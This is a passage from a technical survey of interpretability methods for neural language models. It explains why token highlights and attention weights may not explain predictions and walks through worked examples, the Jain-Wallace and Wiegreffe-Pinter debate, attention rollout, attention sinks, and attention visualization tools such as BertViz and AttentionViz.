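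### What a highlight cannot express

A highlight assigns one number to each token, so even perfectly faithful scores cannot represent some rules. In the ordered-pair shortcut, for example, the label depends on which marker comes first, but the best possible highlight marks both tokens whichever label the model chooses. A developer would see that the two tokens matter but would have to compare many examples to discover that their order decides the label. Similarly, highlighting "3", "out", "of" and "10" does not show whether each token counts separately or only the whole phrase counts.

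Negation can make the scores misleading. Suppose a model gives "good" a score of 1, "not" a score of 0, "not good" a score of −1 and an empty text a score of 0. Removing "not" from "not good" raises the output by 2, and removing "good" raises it by 1, so by removal effect both words count against a positive verdict. LIME with equal weights, or Shapley values, average each word's effect with and without the other:

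$$\text{not: } \tfrac12(0 - 2) = -1, \qquad \text{good: } \tfrac12(1 - 1) = 0.$$

The word "good" now appears irrelevant, although the phrase would not be negative without it. Both results follow from their definitions, but neither shows that "not" reverses the meaning of "good".

Real examples are just as hard to interpret. In a negative review with the phrase "very little positive", Huang and Chan's method highlights the whole phrase, while other methods tend to highlight "positive" or a word near it. *Revisiting subword tokenization* (2024) examined words with a negative prefix or suffix. The pieces of the word itself got high scores when a language model judged the word's sentiment, but the scores showed no clear pattern when the model judged whether the word was a negation.

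Some rules are not tied to any particular word. Bastings and colleagues give the example of a model that responds to a certain grammatical construction at a certain position, and doubt that a person could recognise even this simple rule from a dozen highlighted texts. A rule based on length is another example. If a model's score rises by 0.01 for every token in a review, deleting any word lowers it by 0.01, so all the words get the same score. A display that divides by the largest score then colours the entire review at full strength. Replacing words with a mask token instead keeps the length the same, so every word scores 0 and the map is blank.

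## Whether attention weights explain a prediction

A transformer, the design behind BERT and Llama, computes *attention weights* as it processes a text, and these look like token scores. Each weight gives the share that one token position takes from another. The weights are never negative, and for each position they add up to one. A program can draw them as a heatmap with almost no extra computation. Since 2019, researchers have disagreed about whether such a heatmap explains the model's answer.

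### How a model computes attention

Each layer of a transformer has several *heads*. To update the vector at one position, a head transforms it into a *query* $q$. It also transforms the vector at every position $j$ into a *key* $k_j$ and a *value* $v_j$. The weights depend on how well the query matches each key, and the output is a weighted sum of the values:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}{\sum_m e^{q\cdot k_m/\sqrt d}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j.$$

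Here $d$ is the number of entries in a key. The first formula, the *softmax*, makes the weights positive and makes them sum to one.

Suppose a head updates the word "film" in the text "dull film". BERT adds a separator token after the text to mark its end. Each key has four entries, so $\sqrt d = 2$.

| | dull | film | separator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query · key | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Divided by 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
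| Exponential | 2.72 | 1.00 | 7.39 |
| Weight | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Value | (3, −4) | (1, 1) | (0.1, 0) |
| Weight × value | (0.73, −0.98) | (0.09, 0.09) | (0.07, 0) |

The output is (0.89, −0.89), and nearly all of it comes from "dull". The separator has two thirds of the weight but adds almost nothing, because its value vector is close to zero. A heatmap of the weights would still colour the separator most strongly.

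BERT routinely gives large attention weights to tokens that contribute little. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) ran BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages and measured the length of each weighted value vector. Separators had large weights but contributed little, and the larger the weight on a separator, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). BERT also gave common words shorter value vectors than rare ones, while its weights hardly depended on how common a word was. A picture of the weights therefore doesn't show one of the ways BERT reduces the influence of uninformative words.

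The separator contributes almost nothing to the output directly, but its weight keeps the other two weights small. If we delete the separator, those weights rise to 0.73 and 0.27, and the output becomes (2.46, −2.66), about three times as large.

### The argument that attention explains

The case for reading attention weights as an explanation has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An attention weight shows how much information the model takes from a word.
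2. The information it takes determines its output.
3. Therefore the weights show why the model gave that output.

The separator is a counterexample to the first premise. That premise also assumes that each position stands for one word. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, point out that this is false for an LSTM, because it passes information along the sentence before attention is applied. The vector at "film" may already contain information about "dull", so its weight applies to the word in its context.

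The second premise is true of a model in which only the weighted sum reaches the output. But the conclusion also seems to require that different weights would have given a different output, which does not follow from the premise. If the model would have called a review negative whatever the weights were, the weights are a poor explanation of why it did so.

### Different weights with the same prediction

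In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested whether attention weights explain a prediction in text classification, question answering and judging whether one sentence follows from another. The texts ranged from film reviews to hospital discharge notes. Their main model was an LSTM with one attention layer on top, which they compared with a simpler network that processes each word separately and then takes a weighted average.

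They first compared the ranking of words by attention with rankings by gradient and by *leave-one-out*, the change in output after deleting a word. The table gives the average Kendall rank correlation.

| Texts | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, leave-one-out | Simple network, gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| Posts about baseball | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.65 |
| Notes on diabetic patients | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
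| Questions about news articles | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.48 |

Jain and Wallace acknowledge that the gradient and leave-one-out are not a gold standard. Irrelevant words may also add noise to the correlations, but that noise should have lowered the agreement between these two methods too, and they agreed with each other more than with attention on nearly every task. Attention agreed with them much better in the simple network, which suggests that the weaker agreement in the LSTM comes from the way it mixes information across words.

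They then kept the trained network fixed and shuffled its attention weights among the words 100 times. For many texts, the output typically changed little, even where one word had held most of the attention. Finally, they searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals while changing the output by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They often found weights that were almost as different from the originals as they could be. For one negative review, the original heatmap highlighted "waste" and the adversarial one highlighted "was", but the output was 0.01 both times.

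A little algebra shows why this is easy. With two classes, the model multiplies the weighted sum of its inner vectors $h_t$ by a fixed vector $\theta$, so the class score is

$$\theta\cdot\sum_t \alpha_t h_t = \sum_t \alpha_t s_t, \qquad s_t = \theta\cdot h_t.$$

Suppose three words have $s$ = 2, 2 and −1. The weights (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) both give a score of 1.7, although the heatmap's peak moves from the first word to the second. A review of 179 words has 179 weights but only one score, so many different sets of weights can give the same score. If the LSTM has spread the same information over many positions, most of the $s_t$ are similar and almost any weights give about the same score.

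Diabetes was the exception. When the model identified a diabetic patient, changing the attention weights usually changed the output a lot, probably because a few words in the notes were decisive.

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) set the largest attention weight to zero and rescaled the rest, using models that mostly attended to whole sentences. The predicted class stayed the same for more than 84% of the texts in each of four datasets. This is weak evidence against attention as an explanation, because a text about sport may have several sentences that each reveal its topic. Their comparison with gradients is stronger evidence. They ranked the attended items and removed them in order until the prediction changed. For 10 of 16 models, ranking by the gradient with respect to each weight required fewer removals than ranking by the weight itself in more than half of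 the texts. They conclude that attention "noisily predicts" importance.

### The reply of Wiegreffe and Pinter

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the correlation results but reject the conclusion drawn from altered weights. They propose four tests, all using LSTMs on two-class tasks.

They first trained the same models with equal attention weights for all words. On the two news tasks, this lowered F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01. They dropped these tasks because a model that does not need attention cannot be used to test whether attention explains anything. Dropping them removes part of Jain and Wallace's evidence, including their lowest correlations.

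Next they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The weights for short review sentences were fairly stable across models, but those for patients without diabetes varied widely, so very different adversarial weights are less surprising for these patients.

The third test used the LSTM's attention weights, held fixed, to guide a simple network that processes each word without its neighbours. If the weights were arbitrary, they should not improve its predictions. The table gives F1 for the LSTM and the guided network.

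| | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Guided by equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Guided by weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Guided by the LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Guided by an adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

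The LSTM's weights were better guides than the weights the simple network learned for itself.

The adversary in the last row comes from the fourth test. Jain and Wallace had searched for new weights separately for each text, without asking whether any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a complete second model $a$ to imitate the outputs of the original model $b$ while attending differently. For each text it minimised

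$$\text{difference in output} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b),$$

where KL measures how far the two sets of weights diverge and λ sets how much this counts. Such models exist. On all four tasks they reached an average distance of at least 0.4, on a scale that ends at 0.69, and were about as accurate as the originals. But separate searches had made the weights look easier to change than they are, and the adversaries' weights were poor guides for the simple network on every task except anaemia.

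The guided network shows that the LSTM's weights tend to mark words that are informative about the label, which reflects the data as well as the model. Like removing pixels and retraining, this test is weakened by its dependence on what a second network can learn. An adversary's weights can also accurately describe how the adversary combines its word vectors, which already contain information from the surrounding words, even if those weights are useless to a network that sees each word in isolation.

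### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about what counts as an explanation. Jain and Wallace argue that if very different attention weights give the same output, nobody can say the model produced that output because of the particular weights it used. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers "an explanation", though not the only one. They accept that an explanation should be unique if it is meant to show which inputs were responsible for the output, but not if it only has to be plausible. On this point the two papers are closer than their titles suggest, and Wiegreffe and Pinter also warn against looking to attention for "one true, faithful interpretation".

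They also disagree about whether an experimenter may change the attention weights and leave the rest of the model alone. Wiegreffe and Pinter object that the model learned to compute its weights together with its other parts, so weights from outside do not show what the model could have done. This is a good objection to treating the adversarial heatmap as an equally good explanation, but it is less convincing against the shuffling experiment. If the output barely changes under almost any weights, then it did not depend much on the actual weights, wherever the replacements came from. The original heatmap would still correctly show where the attention went, but it would be a misleading explanation of the answer.

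Tutek and Šnajder tried to repair the model instead. One of their methods adds a penalty during training,

$$\frac{\delta}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\|h_t - e_t\|^2,$$

which keeps each inner vector $h_t$ close to the embedding $e_t$ of its own word (δ sets the strength and $T$ is the number of words). They count it as a success if predictions then become more sensitive to changes in the weights. Their definition of faithfulness is closer to plausibility, however, because it requires the weight to fall on words that a human reader would consider relevant.

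Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019), in *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, trained attention directly on words that people had marked as reasons. They checked the result against the model's behaviour by masking words one at a time, and reported that the trained weights pointed to the words that mattered most.

### From recurrent networks to transformers

Both sides in 2019 studied networks with a single attention layer close to the output, so their numbers do not apply to transformers, but the reasons for caution still do. The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 grids of weights for one text, and every layer mixes information between tokens again. Skip connections also let each position's vector bypass the attention step, which the weights don't show.

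Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace the weights back to the input. Both average the heads in each layer and allow for the skip connection by mixing the weights $W$ equally with the identity matrix:

$$A = 0.5\,W + 0.5\,I.$$

*Attention rollout* then treats each entry of $A$ as the proportion of information that passes along one link. It multiplies the proportions along each path from the output position to an input token and adds up the products, which is the same as multiplying the matrices of all the layers. *Attention flow* treats the entries as link capacities and computes the maximum flow from the output position to the token.

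Take two tokens, "key" and "cabinets", and two layers. In the first layer, "key" attends to the two tokens with weights 0.2 and 0.8, and "cabinets" with 0.4 and 0.6. In the second, "key" uses 0.6 and 0.4. After mixing with the identity matrix, the first-layer rows are (0.6, 0.4) and (0.2, 0.8), and the second-layer row for "key" is (0.8, 0.2). For the final vector at "key", the three methods give:

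| | From "key" | From "cabinets" |
|---|---|---|
| Last-layer weights | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Rollout | 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48 |
| Flow | 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6 |

The flow scores do not add up to one because the method computes each input token's score separately and can use the same attention connection for more than one token.

Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a small transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. They compared each token's score with the effect of replacing that token with an unknown-word marker. In the last layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for the raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. But on a compact version of BERT trained to judge sentiment, the correlations with input gradients were only 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14. The higher correlations may therefore depend on a small model and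 a task in which one noun decides the answer.

A more basic limitation of rollout is that it never uses the class score, so for a photograph of a cat and a dog it produces the same map whether the question is "why cat?" or "why dog?". It also leaves out the value vectors and the layers between the attention steps. *AtMan* (2023) tried rollout on models that generate text and got a precision of 23.1 for finding the relevant part of a passage, against 73.7 for its own method, which alters the attention and observes the output. Flow was too slow to test on large language models. Its computing time can grow with the fourth power of the text's length, so doubling the length can multiply the time by 16.

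### Attention sinks

In models that generate text, each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens, so the first tokens are visible to nearly all the others. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases rollout and flow towards the start of the text. The first tokens also receive far more weight than their visibility alone would explain.

Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, named such tokens *attention sinks*. They attribute this behavior to the softmax, which forces the weights to sum to one, so a head with no relevant token to attend to still has to put its weight somewhere. They tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters by running a Llama model on a long book while keeping only 1,024 tokens in memory. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better.

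| Tokens in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The 1,024 most recent | 5,158 |
| The first 4 and the 1,020 most recent | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4, and the 1,020 most recent | 5.60 |

Four line breaks worked almost as well as the original words, so the model needed something in those positions but hardly needed the words' meaning. The separator in "dull film" had the same effect on a small scale. A heatmap that highlights the first token therefore correctly shows that the model depends on it, but doesn't explain why the model chose one continuation over another.

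*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 200 studies of attention sinks. In Llama and other common language models, the first token often has the largest weight in 98% of heads. In BERT, the sinks are mostly the special tokens at the ends of passages. In vision transformers, they are patches of plain background, so the brightest spots on a photograph's attention map can fall on an empty wall. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) describes weaker sinks that appear in the middle layers and last for a varying number of layers.

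*Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) recommends hiding the sinks in a translation model, where they are language tags and punctuation marks. But *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks often gather information from the words before them, so hiding them may remove something the model uses. Rescaling the remaining weights can also make a practically inactive head look strongly focused on one word. For example, if a head gives 0.95 to the first token, which is then hidden, and 0.04 and 0.01 to two words, the rescaled weights are 0.8 and 0.2.

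### Combining weights with gradients

Gradients can show which of the large weights affect the class score. If $g$ is the gradient of that score with respect to a head's output, then the gradient with respect to one weight is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial \alpha_j} = g\cdot v_j.$$

A token with a tiny value vector therefore gets a tiny gradient. In the "dull film" example with $g = (1, -1)$, weight times gradient is 1.71 for "dull", 0 for "film" and 0.07 for the separator, so the sink nearly disappears. (The formula lets one weight change while the others stay fixed, which the softmax would never allow. Anyone who accepts Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to altered weights should have some doubts here too.)

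Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, apply this to every layer. They multiply each weight by its gradient, set negative products to zero and average over the heads:

$$\bar A = \text{average over heads of } (\nabla A \odot A)^+.$$

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The relevance table $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it by $R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$. For a classifier, the scores are the row of $R$ for the token the model uses to compute its answer.

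Suppose one head gives a word a weight of 0.6 with a gradient of 0.5, and another gives it 0.9 with a gradient of −1. Rollout would average the weights to 0.75. The gradient method multiplies each weight by its gradient and sets negative products to zero, which gives 0.3 for the first head and 0 for the second, an average of 0.15. The zero hides how strongly the second head counted against the class. Because the gradients are computed for a chosen class, the maps for "cat" and "dog" can differ. *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), an earlier paper by the same researchers, replaces the raw weights with relevance scores similar to those of layer-wise relevance propagation.

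Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared the rankings across five kinds of network, including BERT with an extra attention layer on top. Deleting the word with the largest weight changed 8.4% of predictions with one form of attention and 5.4% with another. Deleting the word with the largest product of weight and gradient changed 11.7% and 8.2%. They then multiplied the weights by a learned score for each word that does not depend on its context. With this change, deleting the word with the largest product changed up to 14.0% of predictions, but ranking by weight alone did slightly worse than before.

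### Whether the highlighted word helped or hurt

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show whether a word supported the prediction or counted against it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They remove the word or image region with the largest score, ignoring its sign, and record the change in the model's confidence. If the score was positive but the confidence rises, the explanation has the direction wrong. They tried nine methods on six tasks and removed features in three ways. These are the shares of wrong directions for four variants:

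| Score | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In 28 to 40% of cases, the model became more confident without the feature that received the most attention. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the weights' lack of a sign, but that seems to be only part of the problem. The scores in the last row are never negative either, yet they did much better than the plain weights, presumably because the size of the gradient helps identify features with a larger effect.

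The test also somewhat favours weight times gradient, because that product is the first-order estimate of how much the score falls when a weight is set to zero, which is what one of the three removal methods does. The advantage of weight times gradient is too large to dismiss for this reason, but it shrank in more complicated models. Violations generally became more common as the researchers added layers, and none of the nine methods avoided them everywhere.

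### How researchers judge attention in 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews mostly agree with the critics that raw attention weights don't reliably explain a prediction. Mondal and Jagtap (2026), in *In Transformer We Trust?*, consider them unreliable as a causal explanation but note that people still use them widely to debug models. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) warns that a token can have a large weight without mattering to the predicted class, and *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (2025) recommends combining attention with gradients or with tests that alter the input. In the planted-shortcut experiments on BERT, multiplying by the gradient helped in some networks and failed in others, which is some reason to check such combinations for each model.

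Some researchers still use attention weights but claim less for them. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses rollout because it stays close to how a vision transformer routes information between patches, and states that the map does not depend on the predicted class. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses words such as "influence" only for what the multiplied matrices describe, not for what happens to the model's inner vectors. Under that definition, a factory inspector can use the map to see which parts of a picture could have reached the classifier, but needs a gradient or a removal test to find out which of them changed the prediction.

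## Interactive views of attention in transformers

Transformers have so many attention weights that they are hard to inspect. The language model GPT-2 small, like the smaller version of BERT, has 144 heads, each with its own table of weights. In GPT-2, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the nine tokens of "The quick, brown fox jumps over the lazy" have 45 weights per head, or 6,480 in total. Interactive viewers make the weights manageable by letting the user select heads, average them, or replace each table with a simpler picture.

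All three options hide some information. Selecting one head hides the other 143, and with so many to choose from, some will fit almost any idea by chance. Averaging can hide the only head that matters. Suppose 11 heads each give 0.95 of their attention to the first token and 0.01 to a noun, while the twelfth gives 0.05 to the first token and 0.9 to the noun. The averages are 0.875 for the first token and 0.084 for the noun, which barely show the twelfth head's focus on the noun. Simpler pictures usually drop weak connections or distort distances.

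### One sentence in BertViz

Vig (2019), in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, introduced BertViz, which shows attention at three scales. A user who enters the unfinished fox sentence and chooses GPT-2 could proceed as follows:

1. The *model view* shows a grid of thumbnails, with one row per layer and one column per head. The user looks for distinctive shapes and clicks on one to enlarge it.
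2. The *head view* prints the sentence in two columns and draws lines from each attending token on the left to the tokens it attends to on the right. Heavier lines mean larger weights. In one head, each word has a line to the word before it. In another, the lines spread roughly evenly over the earlier words, except the first.
3. If the user selects "lazy", only its lines remain, and shading on the right shows how much weight each word receives.
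4. The *neuron view* shows how the head computes those weights. It displays the query for "lazy", the key for each earlier token, their products entry by entry, the sums of these products and the final weights.

The neuron view gives a more accurate picture of the head with the evenly spread lines. The weights fall with distance from "lazy", and a few entries of the products seem to cause this. The queries are also nearly the same for every word but the first, so the weights seem to depend little on what the words mean.

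Large products in this view affect the attention weights only if they differ between tokens. Suppose the query is (2, 1), and the keys of the three preceding words, starting with the nearest, are (3, 4), (2, 4) and (1, 4). The first entry contributes 6, 4 and 2 to the scores, and the second contributes 4 each time. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, so the second entry has no effect on the weights.

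Vig suggested that changing the relevant entries could make GPT-2 attend to earlier parts of a text, but did not test this. BertViz leaves out the value vectors, which determine what an attention weight adds to the output.

Vig also used the head view to look for gender bias. Given "The doctor asked the nurse a question. She", GPT-2 continued as if "She" meant the nurse. When "He" replaced "She", it continued as if "He" meant the doctor. One head attended from "She" strongly to "nurse" and from "He" more to "doctor". This is a reasonable lead, but if each head's largest weight fell at random on one of the nine tokens up to and including "She", about 16 of the 144 heads would attend most to "nurse". Showing that this head contributes to the bias would require changing it and generating the text again.

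### Checking a pattern against more text

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) combines a similar view with a searchable copy of *The Wizard of Oz* in which every word has grammatical labels. The user selects a word, optionally with some heads, and the program lists the 50 places in the book where BERT's internal vectors are most similar to those of the selection.

One head in their example attended from "of" to the next word, and it did the same in all 50 matches. The next word was often a possessive such as "his" or "her", and Hoover and colleagues took this as a sign that the head had learned to attend to possessives after prepositions. But the search started from the phrase "of her", so similar phrases were likely to come up anyway. The result still suggests that the head passes on information about the next word and not just its position.

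A second search shows the risk of selecting heads by their weights. Hoover and colleagues hid the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city". When the search used all the heads in one layer, 18 of the 50 matches had the pattern of a verb and its direct object, like "escape" and "din". No single head produced this pattern. When the researchers selected the six heads that attended most to "din", the search mostly found objects of prepositions. Two heads together recovered the direct objects but also picked up determiners such as "the".

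Yeh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *AttentionViz*, plotted the queries and keys from 200 sentences together, with one scatterplot per head. Ideally, a query lies close to the keys it attends to. But attention depends on the dot product and not on distance, so the researchers used two adjustments that leave the weights unchanged. They added the same vector $v$ to every key, and multiplied the queries by a number $c$ while dividing the keys by it:

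$$q\cdot(k_j+v)=q\cdot k_j+q\cdot v, \qquad (cq)\cdot(k_j/c)=q\cdot k_j.$$

The first adjustment adds the same amount to all the scores for a given query, which doesn't change the softmax output, and the second leaves the scores themselves unchanged. With suitable choices of $v$ and $c$, the average rank correlation between distance and dot product was −0.94 for BERT and −0.79 for GPT-2, where −1 would be ideal. The program then flattens vectors of 64 numbers into two or three dimensions, which adds distortion. One expert who saw the plots asked how to know whether to trust them.

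Some heads formed spirals, in which tokens attended to the next token. Others formed clusters of identical words, in which tokens attended to themselves and to other copies of the word. For a vision transformer, Yeh and colleagues made artificial pictures with gradual changes in brightness and colour. One head grouped grey patches by brightness, and another coloured patches by hue.

In another head, each patch attended only to itself. The researchers then found a correlation of 0.94 between the two matrices that compute the head's queries and keys. Since both matrices transform a patch in nearly the same way, its query resembles its own key. The correlation is stronger evidence than the plot alone because it comes from the model's weights.

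The viewer's designers interviewed five machine-learning researchers before building it. Afterwards they demonstrated it to four experts, two of whom had taken part in the first round, and asked for their opinions. The experts especially liked seeing all the heads at once, though some worried that it could be overwhelming. Nobody measured whether the experts reached correct conclusions. The papers on BertViz and exBERT report no user evaluation.

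### How common the patterns are and whether they matter

Measuring attention over many texts can show whether a pattern holds beyond one sentence. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) found four BERT heads that on average give more than half their attention to the previous token, and five that give more than half to the next one. GPT-2 also has previous-token heads, and *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019) uses BertViz to show one in layer 4.

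*The heads hypothesis* (2021) classifies attention heads with a statistical test instead of by eye. For each role, it defines the set of tokens that a head should attend to. For a "local" head, these are the current token and the two on either side. In a sentence of 20 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly would give these five tokens 25% of it, so a head that gives them 80% favours nearby words. One head can have several roles.

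*A Primer in BERTology* (2020) reports that fewer than half of BERT's attention heads show the varied patterns that could reflect grammar or meaning, at least after training on a standard set of language tasks. It also reports that the patterns of most of the important heads are not even potentially interpretable.

A frequent attention pattern can still have little effect on the model's output. Switching a head off and checking whether the output changes would test this, but the papers on BertViz, exBERT and AttentionViz do not do so for the heads they describe. Yeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing most of a transformer's heads may have had little effect on its performance, so a head with a striking pattern could be unnecessary. *What Does BERT Look At?* used gradients as a partial check and found that changing the large attention weights on separator tokens would hardly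 change BERT's output.

### Tracing influence through the layers

*LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) uses estimated importance to choose which heads to display. The program starts from the predicted token and works backwards through the layers, keeping only connections whose estimated contribution exceeds a threshold. Clicking on a connection shows which head was mainly responsible, with a map of its attention weights beside a map of its contributions. The weights sum to one, while the contributions sum to the head's importance at that step. A head that puts a weight of 0.9 on one word but has an importance of only 0.02 therefore looks strong in the first map and faint in the second.

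The threshold can hide effects that are large only in combination. For example, a threshold of 0.04 removes ten connections that each contribute 0.03, although together they contribute 0.3.

The contributions are also estimates rather than experimental results. The experimental alternative is *activation patching*, which replaces one internal value with the value from a contrasting sentence and runs the model again. This needs a separate run for every component tested, and Tufanov and colleagues report that their method is about 100 times faster. A sensible approach would be to find a few candidates with their graph and then patch those. Tufanov and colleagues report no user evaluation. *VISIT* (2023) also draws GPT-2 as a flow graph and uses it to revisit a mechanism that other researchers had analysed.

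Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), in *InTraVisTo*, draw the flow of influence as bands of different widths. If $x$ is the vector at one position and attention adds the vector $\delta$ to it, the band for attention gets the share

$$\frac{\|\delta\|}{\|\delta\|+\|x\|}.$$

The program divides this share among the tokens in proportion to their attention weights, averaged over the heads. The formula ignores the direction of the update. If $x$ is (3, 0), an update of (3, 0) doubles the vector and an update of (−3, 0) reduces it to zero, but both get a share of 50%.

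A second display shows the word that best matches the model's internal vector at each layer and position. Brunello and colleagues used both displays to study an error by a Mistral model, which reversed the number 13843234 as 43234381 instead of 43234831. At the first wrong digit, the correct "8" appeared in the output of one *feed-forward block*, a part of the network that processes each position separately. They suspected that the model had computed the right digit but failed to pass it on. In the flow diagram, this block had 1.7% of the flow and the others in the same layer had at least 1.8%, a difference too small to be strong evidence for their suspicion.

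They then replaced the part of an internal vector that represented "3" with one that represented "8". With this change, the model wrote 432348313, which has all eight digits correct and an extra digit at the end. This shows that the vector affects the digit. It is weaker evidence about what caused the error, because inserting an "8" would probably have produced an "8" whatever the cause.

### Comparing token scores

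*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool of the same name that shows attention views in the same window as token scores from gradients and LIME. Users can see where the methods disagree, then edit the text to test what the highlights suggest.

Tenney and colleagues used word-importance maps and edited sentences to examine a BERT model for film reviews. The model correctly classified all 56 test sentences containing "not", including "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." For that sentence, the maps suggested that "not" and "ultimate" were important. Deleting "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and replacing "ultimate" with "worst" made it mildly positive. The edits confirm that both words affect the prediction, but they don't show which attention heads were involved. The paper presents case studies but no user evaluation.

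### Viewers for teaching

*Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) presents a viewer for people who want to learn how transformers work. It runs GPT-2 in a web browser and shows one layer and one head at a time. Learners can type their own text, watch the program turn queries and keys into attention weights, and see the probabilities for the next token. The site has had more than 490,000 users.

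In a first study, 145 people tried both the viewer and a blog post, and 74% preferred the viewer. The researchers then added a guided tour and ran a second study with 90 people, who each used the viewer, a blog post or a video. Participants had up to 45 minutes to study and then took a seven-question multiple-choice quiz. The viewer group answered 73.3% correctly, significantly more than either other group (p = 0.021 for both). On the questions about attention, its advantage was only marginally significant (p = 0.056 for both). The video group rated their understanding about as highly as the viewer group did, despite lower quiz scores.

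The researchers excluded 38 of the original 128 participants, for reasons such as spending too little time or failing simple questions about their material. Because these exclusions came after people had received their material, they may have removed different kinds of people from each group. The quiz tested general knowledge of attention, such as what queries and keys do, rather than whether learners could interpret the attention map of a particular sentence.

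*AnimatedLLM* (Kasner and Dušek, 2026) is simpler and meant for people without technical training. Its four animated views, each with a simple and a detailed version, use stored outputs of real models to explain text generation and training. Kasner and Dušek showed early versions to high-school students at public events and describe the feedback as generally positive, but report no measurements.

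### Attention maps in generated video

Video generators have even more attention maps. Cole and Grierson (2025), in *Attention of a Kiss*, studied a version of the open model Wan 2.1 with 30 layers of 12 heads. The model turns random noise into a video over a series of steps. At each step, every region of the video attends to the words of the prompt, which gives 360 maps per word. Four prompts, run twice each with 15 steps, produced 93,840 attention videos for the words the researchers tracked. Their viewer first shows an average over all layers and heads, and users can then open single layers or heads.

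The averaged map for "cat" highlighted the cat, and the map for "car" tracked the car as it moved across the picture. When the cat played with a ball, the maps for "cat" and "ball" overlapped. The map for "romantic" diffusely highlighted the whole scene. At the second of the 15 steps, the maps already showed the rough composition, although the video still looked like noise.

These maps have to be read differently from a heatmap of a sentence, because each region's attention weights sum to one over the words of the prompt, not over the picture. A region may be dim in the map for "cat" because another word received more of its attention. Cole and Grierson, who also used the maps as material for video art, present their observations as a way to build intuition, not as proof. They did not test whether altering the attention would change the video.

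### Why a head attends where it does

Even a head that always attends to the right word can do so for different reasons. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, point out that the dot product of a query and a key is a single number, which conceals how the two tokens interact. For example, the query (2, 1) gives a score of 4 with both the key (2, 0) and the key (0, 4). The two keys get the same weight, although one matches the query's first entry and the other matches its second. A viewer that displays only the weights can't distinguish them.

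Their method looks for the parts of queries and keys that carry a chosen feature, such as whether an item belongs to the category named in a question. It averages the products of query and key entries over matching pairs, does the same for non-matching pairs, and subtracts:

$$\Delta C = \mathbb E[qk^\top \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb E[qk^\top \mid \text{no match}].$$

Suppose the query is always (2, 1), and the average key is (3, 4) for matching items and (1, 4) for the others. Then

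$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}4 & 0\\ 2 & 0\end{pmatrix}.$$

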